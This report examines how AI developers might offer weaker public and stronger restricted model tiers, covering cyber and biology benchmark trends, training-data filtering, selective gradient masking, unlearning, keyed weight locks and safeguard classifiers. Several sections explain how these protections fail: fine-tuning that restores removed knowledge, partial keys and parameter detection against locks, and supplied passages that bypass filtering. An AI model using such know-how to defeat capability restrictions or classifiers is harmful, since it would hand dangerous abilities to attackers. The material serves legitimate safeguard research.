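Epoch AI found a similar gap when it combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, compared with about three months for GPT-5.5. This doesn't by itself show that hacking had advanced more than general ability, because a model that is ahead of the trend in everything will also be ahead in hacking. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*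 explains that the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace. The index can therefore reveal a sudden jump by one model, but not whether hacking is advancing faster than other skills over the long run.

A dangerous skill can also lag behind the score meant to measure it. ExploitBench awards points for each step towards a full attack. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Kimi K3, another Chinese model, a score of 32%. Yet in 41 tasks the model produced no exploits that could run an attacker's code, while the leading models averaged 20 such exploits. A model may therefore have much of the general skill that an attack requires for a while before it can complete one. Developers probably can't rely on this gap, because a modest improvement might be enough for the model to complete the last step.

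A model that specializes in coding isn't always unusually good at hacking. Meta tested its coding-focused Code World Model because strong programming skills might help automate attacks. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model did about as well as other open models at hacking, or worse. Meta had not yet tried retraining it for malicious purposes, so these results may understate what it could do.

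The biological evidence is thinner. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) examined 32 language models and found that those better at generating biological sequences also produced hazardous ones more often, with a partial rank correlation of 0.821 after controlling for how often each model refused. This links hazardous biological ability to useful biological ability, not to general ability, but it still matters for tiered access because a developer that wants to offer the public a strong biology assistant can't assume that only the harmless part of the skill will improve.

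### Why correlated abilities may still be separable

Benchmark correlations are measured across AI models that companies have chosen to build, and they could exist because most of those companies were trying to improve everything at once. Similarly, powerful engines and good stereos are correlated across cars because manufacturers who spend more on one usually spend more on the other, but removing the stereo doesn't slow the car down.

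Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, so even a correlation of 0.95 would not show which one we are in.

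How a developer can offer tiered access depends on how closely dangerous abilities follow general ability. If hacking skill comes with general ability, the developer can make a public version worse at hacking only by making it worse in general, so it would have to rely on filters and on vetting its users. If hacking skill instead depends on work aimed at it, the developer could skip the work that makes a model good at developing exploits and lose little else.

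After accounting for general capability, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern that provides some evidence for the contingent view. Models at one end of the pattern were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Most were versions of Claude, hence the "Claudiness" of the title. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out a method for scoring models on a single scale, also acknowledges that one model may be better at coding while another is better at handling images.

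Even a clear pattern of this kind would show only that extra effort can raise one ability above the others. Withholding a capability requires keeping it below the others, which may be harder. A model given no training on exploits could still work them out from what it knows about programming. The only way to find out is to train two models that differ in one respect and compare them.

### Narrow biological models

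Researchers have run that experiment on biological design tools, which are narrow models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. The usual precaution is to leave some data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences from across the living world, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants). Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) note in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that the Evo models were at first poor at predicting the effects of mutations in such viruses.

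That result can't show how much the exclusion achieved, because there is no Evo 2 trained on the full data for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins. They tested, among other things, how well each model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory measurements.

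Removing viruses from the training data had almost no effect on the models' usefulness for other proteins. Moving from the smallest model to the largest improved the agreement for non-viral proteins by about 0.23 on a correlation scale, whether or not the training data included viruses. For viral proteins, the improvement was 0.196 with the full data and 0.071 without the viral data. The filtered models got 99% of the unfiltered models' gain from greater size on non-viral proteins, but only 36% on viral ones. Because the researchers changed the training data themselves, this is much better evidence that dangerous abilities can be separated from general ability than a correlation across models would be.

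But 36% is above zero because some of what a model learns from other proteins carries over to viruses, so even a narrow model has a small general factor of its own. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and the researchers could not be confident that there was any loss for the others.

Restriction is easier here than for a chatbot. The developer knows the main hazard in advance and can find it in databases where biologists have already labelled the sequences by virus. Someone designing an industrial enzyme loses almost nothing if those sequences are filtered out. The loss falls mainly on virologists and vaccine researchers, a small group, many of whom work at institutions that could vouch for them. Managed access would be a natural arrangement, with the filtered model available to everyone and the full one hosted by the developer for approved laboratories. Training both versions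 is affordable because these models are much smaller than leading language models.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that, in practice, developers of such models typically release the weights. Everyone then gets the same filtered version, and virologists have no higher tier to apply to. Small models are also easier for others to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues found that fine-tuning could restore much of what the filtering had removed, as did Wei and colleagues. Managed access to the full model would not prevent this if anyone could download and retrain the filtered one.

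Hazardous capabilities are also hard to measure in specialised biological models. As with general-purpose models, tests can't rule them out, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that running the tests on large biological models takes a lot of computing. Tests of general ability may miss these capabilities altogether because, as Epoch AI says of its own index, a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field. A request to a protein model may also contain only a sequence, without the explanation that people often give a chatbot, so the developer has even less information for judging its purpose.

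### Specialised versions of general models

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life sciences research, is a specialised version of a general-purpose model, though it may look narrow because OpenAI offers it for one field and only to organisations it has approved. The updated version combines the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, with further strength in areas such as drug discovery. Restricting GPT-Rosalind therefore withholds only what it can do beyond the general models the public already has, whereas restricting Evo 2 would withhold most of that model's abilities.

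On OpenAI's own tests, this is not a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports these accuracy scores:

| Field | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's score as a share of GPT-Rosalind's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | 91% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% | 94% |
| Help with laboratory work | 63.2% | 55.8% | 88% |

The first version, released in April, had a similarly modest lead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that the model beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in the research benchmark LABBench2. OpenAI also published a plugin that connects models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, and anyone can use it with the company's general models. This makes sense for a company that wants to help scientists, but it leaves many of the useful tools outside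 the restricted tier.

The restriction could still be useful despite these figures. The tests cover legitimate research, and a small average lead could hide a large one on some dangerous task. The largest gap is in laboratory work, where a novice trying to make a biological weapon would probably need the most help. The scores also measure what the models can do, and the public version may refuse to do some of it. If GPT-5.5 refuses a virologist's question that GPT-Rosalind answers, restricting GPT-Rosalind withholds more than the table suggests. But most of the protection then comes from the safeguards on GPT-5.5, and it would disappear if those safeguards failed, however carefully OpenAI vetted GPT-Rosalind's users.

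A specialised version may not keep its lead over general-purpose models for long. The general-purpose Astra overtook GPT-5.6 Cyber on ExploitGym, so a company that relied mainly on restricting the specialised model would have given the public a higher-scoring one in an ordinary product release. OpenAI avoided this by restricting the public version of Astra too.

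## Removing or locking a capability inside the model

A developer that wants a weaker public version of a strong model can put safeguards around the model or change the model itself so that the public version lacks a particular capability. If a model has never learned how to grow a dangerous virus, no prompt can get it to explain how, and the developer doesn't have to guess why someone is asking. Removal could also protect open-weight models, whose users can switch off a filter that runs alongside the model.

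Developers can keep material out of the training data, steer knowledge into particular parameters during training, train a finished model to lose an ability, or lock an ability behind a key.

### Leaving material out of the training data

The earliest method is data filtering, in which the developer discards documents on a dangerous subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and used the biology questions in WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test, as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

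The filter has two stages. The first looks for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to discard. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document the blocklist flags, more than 8% of the total.

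The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks. On hazardous biology they scored no better than chance when the researchers had them rate each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could see all the options together, perhaps because they had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. (On the original WMDP biology test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%.)

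The ignorance was also fairly durable. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But this attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. The difficulty of getting such text would stop most novices but not a government.

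Filtering also discards harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The paper also raises a concern about the hazardous documents the classifier misses, since larger models may need fewer examples to learn something dangerous.

A filtered model can still use information given to it in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the hazardous questions. A model with a web search tool could therefore look up what it never learned. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model would add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires finding and combining dozens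 of papers.

A developer that hosts its own model could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a library of dual-use documents only when it is serving trusted users. One filtered model could then serve both tiers. Without such a library, the higher tier would need a second model trained on the full data, and few companies would want to pay for two frontier training runs.

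### Filtering hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied filtering to a much larger model and to a different danger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with far more post-training (training done after pretraining). Both have roughly three trillion parameters. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. The company traced the increase to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning.

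Moonshot removed both before the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

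Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The released model therefore kept about 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points). The protein models trained without viral data kept only 36% of the gain on viral proteins.

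Even the small drop may be partly luck. Moonshot also tested a rival model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test was that small, filtering lowered the model's score by two tasks, and another run might have shown no difference or a larger one. The jump from 7 to 17 is much too big to be luck.

That jump is the more revealing result because Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same pretraining, and Moonshot removed the security material from later training. Unless its filter missed a lot, the model became far better at hacking mainly by practising other things, including coding tasks, which build skills that hacking also needs. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding-agent test Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

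The result leaves open whether filtering could work for hacking, because the model kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and the general training may have made that knowledge more usable. Filtering from the beginning might do more, but it would be a much more expensive experiment. Even with the cuts, the model was very capable at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks.

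### Confining knowledge to parameters the developer can delete

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous documents. In a newer approach, developers train the model on them but control where it stores what it learns. After each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to improve the model's predictions. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed blocking some of these adjustments so that chosen examples change only chosen parameters. The developer can later delete those parameters and the knowledge in them.

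Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject. In one model this was one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units that do further processing. Training then treats each example according to its label:

| Label | During processing | Parameters that change |
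|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | All parameters are active | Only the reserved ones |
| Harmless | The reserved parameters are set to zero | Only the others |
| None, because the label is uncertain | All parameters are active | All of them |

The rule for harmless text trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved parameters. After training, the developer permanently sets those parameters to zero.

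The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved parameters had specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those parameters too. A data filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The leakage also shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging for larger models.

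They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared it with two models trained on filtered text, one without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Masking also slowed learning, which was equivalent to needing about 5% or 6% more computing.

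These models are tiny by current standards and too weak for tests of dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues instead measured how well the models predicted biology text. Like filtering, masking probably wouldn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies.

The method is attractive for tiered access because a single training run produces both versions of the model. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving trusted users the model with its reserved parameters intact and everyone else the model without them. If the method works at full scale, the developer would need the extra 5% or 6% instead of a second training run.

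*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The method trains new hazardous knowledge into a few target experts while freezing the parts that all tokens share. Training on general text updates only the other experts, and the router can't send that text to the target experts. Hazardous knowledge that the other experts already hold should then decay because nothing maintains it. Removing the target experts would leave a model without the hazardous knowledge.

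The decay is probably the hardest part to get right. General text may never mention how to modify a particular virus, so that knowledge could well fade. But ordinary programming text would keep reinforcing most of what a model needs to write an exploit.

### Unlearning in a finished model

Unlearning trains a finished model further to suppress a subject. One method, circuit breaking, uses two sets of text. On harmless text, training keeps the model's internal activity as it was. On dangerous text, it pushes that activity in a direction unrelated to the original, so that later layers can't use it. This takes little computing compared with pretraining, and the developer can keep the original model for trusted users.

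When O'Brien and colleagues simply questioned their models, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and it also made the model bad at using dangerous passages that the researchers supplied. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no hazardous biology in it, quickly brought the dangerous knowledge back. The same training didn't restore that knowledge in the filtered models.

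Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text each of their Wikipedia models needed in fine-tuning before it predicted biology as well as a model with nothing removed. Their example of unlearning was representation misdirection (RMU), which disrupts the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
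| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Unlearning probably leaves most of the knowledge in the parameters and only disrupts the model's access to it. Fine-tuning then only has to restore that access, which is much quicker than teaching the subject again. A model trained on filtered data never learned the subject, so fine-tuning has to teach it.

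Combining data filtering with circuit breaking worked best overall in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, although none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant passage. Training models on hazardous biology documents rewritten to contain errors was less successful and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions.

How much the fragility of unlearning matters depends on how people access the model. People who only send queries to a hosted model can't retrain it, so unlearning could be adequate for a public chat window. If the developer also offers fine-tuning, a customer who trains the model on harmless company documents might restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. Unlearning alone is a weak safeguard for an open-weight model.

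### Tiered Language Models

A lock leaves the capability in the model but makes it available only to people with a key. Earlier locks used a password typed into the prompt and proved weak. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a key that rearranges the model's parameters, and calls the result a Tiered Language Model. A developer could publish one set of weights for everyone and give the key only to approved users.

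The weights have two configurations. In the public configuration, they stay as the developer published them. In the keyed configuration, the user changes the positions of some weights but not their values. The key lists pairs of attention heads, and pairs of individual processing units, to swap between layers. The swaps involve about 5% of all parameters, which are called the tier parameters.

A developer can't add this to an existing model, because rearranging the parameters of an ordinary model wrecks it. Training has to prepare the model for both configurations, and it does so in two stages.

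The first stage is joint pretraining on public text. Call the tier parameters S and all the others R. Let Lₚ be the model's loss in predicting the next token in the public configuration, and Lₖ its loss in the keyed configuration. The two groups of parameters learn from different gradients:

gradient for S = ∇Lₖ

gradient for R = ½∇Lₚ + ½∇Lₖ

The public configuration therefore cannot influence S. It can improve only by relying on R, so it learns to depend less on the parameters that will later hold the private capability.

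In the second stage, the developer freezes R and trains S on private data, such as advanced virology, with the key applied. Because the public configuration still contains S, these changes could affect it too. The training therefore minimises a loss with two terms:

total loss = Lₖ on private data + β × KL(p₀ ‖ p) on public text

p₀ is the public configuration's next-token probability distribution after the first stage, and p is its current one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀ log(p₀/p), is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. A larger β protects the public configuration more but limits how much S can learn from the private material.

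Running both configurations at every step would roughly double the computing needed for pretraining. El Feghali and colleagues found that they could run the keyed one every 20th step with little loss of quality, which adds about 5% to the computing. The public configuration also needs about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. If both increases apply, matching an ordinary public model takes roughly 11% more computing (1.05 × 1.06 ≈ 1.11).

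They trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters and tested three kinds of private capability:

| Private capability | Model | Keyed configuration | Public configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, from 4 billion tokens | 650 million | Improved steadily in Spanish, with stable English | No improvement in Spanish, with stable English |
| Following instructions | 650 million | Win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 steps | Win rate fell to about 15% |
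| Facts from 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Recalled all of them | Recalled none |

In the instruction test, another language model judged the answers. The public configuration scored 15%, as El Feghali and colleagues expected of a model without instruction training. In the biography test, each invented person had an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and only exact answers counted.

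The approach also works with more than two tiers. El Feghali and colleagues built a three-tier version of the smaller model with three keys, each for a different 5% of the parameters. Users in the first private tier apply one key, those in the second apply two and those in the third apply all three, so each tier includes the capabilities of the tiers below it. The model learned German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, from 2 billion tokens each. During each later stage, an extra term in the loss protected the languages it had already learned. All three tiers kept their languages, and the public configuration's loss varied by less than 0.005.

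### How well the lock holds

Anyone can study the published weights, so El Feghali and colleagues attacked the biography model in three ways. First, they fine-tuned the public configuration on half of the biographies and tested it on the other half. It recalled none of them, even after 100 passes through the data. Because the details were invented, they could not be inferred from the first half, so any success would have meant that training had restored access to the hidden information.

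Second, they applied part of the key. Accuracy stayed near zero until they used more than 90% of it. Third, they tried to find the tier parameters by the size of their values. A simple detector had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed items and false alarms) of about 54%. It doesn't show which parameters swap with each other, but it narrows an attacker's search.

El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. Their models are very small, and Spanish and invented biographies stand in for dangerous capabilities. They offer no cryptographic proof that the lock is secure, and they did not try everything a well-funded attacker might, such as a systematic search for the right swaps or an analysis of the model's internal activity.

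Keeping the key secret may be harder than preventing someone from guessing it. The estimated key for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 266 kilobytes, thousands of times smaller than a set of extra weights that would do the same job. A file that small is easy to send to an approved user, such as a hospital, but that user can just as easily pass it on. Everyone in a tier would hold the same key, and the developer couldn't cancel it once the weights were public, so one careless or dishonest user could open the tier to everybody. The lock therefore seems better suited to a few dozen laboratories than to thousands of individual customers.

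The lock also protects only what the model learns in the second stage. Both configurations train on the same public text in the first stage, so if that text covers virology, the public configuration learns it. A developer would have to filter dangerous material out of the public data and teach it only in the second stage.

### Facts and skills

All these methods work better on facts than on skills. A fact such as which mutation lets a virus spread through the air may appear in only a handful of documents, and a model that never sees them is unlikely to guess it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering worked for hazardous biology, while other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

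Hacking skill is similar. A developer can withhold the details of an undisclosed flaw, but Moonshot's result suggests that a model can get most of the ability to find new flaws from learning to program. Removing that ability thoroughly would probably remove much of what people want a coding model for.

A lock doesn't solve this problem. The keyed Tiered Language Model learned to follow instructions in 500 training steps on a public dataset. Someone without the key could probably teach the public configuration to do the same, since it memorised new biographies about as quickly as an ordinary model. But an attacker can't recreate 400 invented biographies this way, because the facts exist nowhere else.

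Many dangerous projects need both rare facts and ordinary knowledge. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need a few rare facts, but would also need to work out why a culture keeps dying, which takes ordinary laboratory knowledge that no developer would want to remove. Withholding the rare facts could still stop the project if they are hard to find elsewhere. This protection may weaken as models improve, because a model that reasons well enough about biology might work out some of the missing facts from the ones it kept.

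## Telling harmful requests from legitimate ones

A model that writes good software will probably keep much of the skill needed to attack software, even if the developer tries to remove it. A developer who offers such a model to the public has to decide which requests it should answer, usually from little more than the text of the request.

### The same words from different people

A request for the most effective ways to hack a particular network could come from an attacker or from a security professional looking for weaknesses to repair, as Anderljung and Hazell (2023) point out in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. Both want the same answer, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use that would rule out either of them.

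In biology, legitimate requests can also look like harmful ones. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

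Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, has safeguard classifiers for these subjects. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to "known good actors" |
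| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, security courses | Allow |

Much of the high-risk class is work that security professionals do every day. Anthropic writes that legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a request doesn't reliably reveal either. Even the prohibited class includes some techniques that defenders regularly use, which Anthropic blocks because they help attackers far more than defenders.

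### How a safeguard classifier works

A safeguard classifier is usually a smaller language model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train one from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what content is permitted or restricted. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and restrict advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A language model then writes many example requests and answers for each rule, and the classifier learns from these. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples.

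Once the classifier is running, an exchange goes through these steps:

1. The user sends a request, and the classifier processes it.
2. The classifier produces a score, which is higher the more the exchange resembles harmful examples.
3. The system compares the score with a cut-off that the developer has chosen.
4. If the score is below the cut-off, the main model starts to answer. If it is above, the system blocks the request or hands it to a weaker model.
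5. The classifier keeps updating the score as the answer appears, and the system can stop the answer partway.

Sharma and colleagues used one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each new token, the answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so users can read the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single classifier that assesses the answer together with the request, since some answers look harmless on their own.

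Running a capable classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing, so the paper's final system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal activity. It adds very little computing because the main model has already done most of the work. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. On a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. A false alarm in the first stage therefore usually uses some extra computing but doesn't affect the user.

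Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Text that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a classifier.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

At launch, Fable 5 passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones. Anthropic now sends offensive security requests to Opus 4.8. It sends requests about biology or chemistry, and a narrow set about building frontier language models, to the newer Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which could help a rival with distillation, get no answer from either model.

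In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched, and the conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back. Opus has its own safeguards and may refuse as well.

Handing requests over to Opus makes both kinds of mistake less harmful. A student with an innocent question about toxins gets a good answer instead of a refusal, and an attacker gets no more than Opus can provide. This works less well for professionals who need the stronger model. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development, because so many of those requests would go to Opus.

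A request that is too dangerous for one model to answer can be acceptable for a less capable one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5.5 hands dual-use biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 5 doesn't hand them on, because Anthropic considers it less capable of the long research tasks that could create a significant risk.

### When blocking is worth the cost

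A developer can compare the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the developer knows. Let B be the benefit lost by blocking a legitimate request, and H the harm done by answering a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, and answering has an expected cost of pH. Blocking is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

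p / (1 − p) > B / H

The left side is the odds of harm. If H is 10,000 times B, the cut-off is odds of 1 to 10,000. The developer should then answer a request with odds of 1 to 100,000 but block one with odds of 1 to 1,000, even though 1,000 out of every 1,001 requests with those odds are innocent.

Information about the user changes the odds that a request is harmful. Suppose a question about viral genetics from an anonymous account has odds of 1 to 1,000 of being harmful. The developer then learns that the user works at a recognised virology laboratory, which is 100 times more common among legitimate askers than among harmful ones. The odds fall to 1 to 100,000, and the right response to the same question changes from blocking to answering. Anthropic says it is starting to factor "account trust signals" into its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5.

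Handing a request to a weaker model also changes the cut-off. If the weaker model's answer keeps 80% of the benefit, B, and does 10% of the harm, H, switching models takes 0.2B from a legitimate user and prevents 0.9H when the request is harmful. The cut-off falls to odds of 1 to 45,000, so the developer should hand over some requests that it shouldn't refuse outright.

H should include only the marginal risk, so the developer should be more willing to answer if an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's attempt to block only the vulnerability searches that other widely available models can't match.

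Anthropic didn't fully follow this reasoning in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, so the added harm was probably close to zero. But the US government had responded to the Amazon findings with export controls on the model, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour anyway. The classifier now blocks it in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocking was perhaps worthwhile for Anthropic as a way to get its model back on the market, but B and H don't include that benefit.

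Nobody can estimate H precisely, especially for a biological attack that might kill anywhere from nobody to millions. Developers can more easily decide how many refusals users will tolerate. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues set a classifier's cut-off to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. A shared refusal rate makes classifiers easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether 0.1% is the right rate.

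### Why most flags are false alarms

Harmful requests are probably a tiny share of what people ask, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags will be innocent. In a made-up example, if 1,000 out of 100 million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag 950 harmful requests and about 500,000 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
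|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 499,995 | 99,499,005 | 99,999,000 |

Only 950 of the 500,945 flags are correct, or about 0.2%, but the classifier is still useful because a flag raises the odds of harm from about 1:100,000 to about 1:526. If H is 10,000 times B, the developer should block all flagged requests, because blocking them prevents harm worth 9.5 million B, while legitimate users lose about 500,000B. The developer should answer the unflagged requests, since their odds of harm are about 1:2,000,000.

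A single flag would be a poor reason to close an account, because more than 500 innocent users would lose their accounts for every attacker who did. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking for users who repeatedly produce suspicious content. If one user in 100,000 were an attacker who sent only harmful requests, and the classifier's errors were independent, then after three flags on three requests the odds that the user was an attacker would be about 69 to 1. But the errors aren't independent, because a virologist's requests resemble one another, and whatever triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. The developer would need information from outside the conversation to tell a persistent attacker from a virologist whose legitimate requests are repeatedly flagged.

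### The trade-off between misuse and use

Anderljung and Hazell propose a similar calculation for a whole safeguard instead of a single request. They call it the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and calculate it by multiplying two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses)

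The value ratio compares the total harm of misuse with the total value of use. In the invented example it is about 0.1, because misuse is 100,000 times rarer than use but 10,000 times more important. The targetedness ratio measures how well the safeguard singles out misuse. Here it is 95 / 0.5, or 190, assuming the safeguard stops every misuse and every use it catches.

The product is 19, so the harm the classifier prevents is 19 times the value it destroys. Withdrawing the model would stop every use and every misuse, so the targetedness ratio would be 1 and the product only 0.1. A developer without a good way to target misuse should therefore leave this imaginary model on the market with no safeguard. With the handover described above, the effect on misuses is 0.9 and the effect on uses is 0.2, which raises the product to about 86.

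Anderljung and Hazell expected many restrictions on capabilities to block legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. The image generator DALL-E 2, for example, had rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A developer has to act before anyone knows what the user will do with an answer, whereas the police or a social media company can look at what happened. They thought restrictions were warranted mainly when later measures wouldn't be enough, the possible harm was large and a targeted method existed. Weapons easily meet the first two criteria, so most of the disagreement is about whether classifiers are targeted enough.

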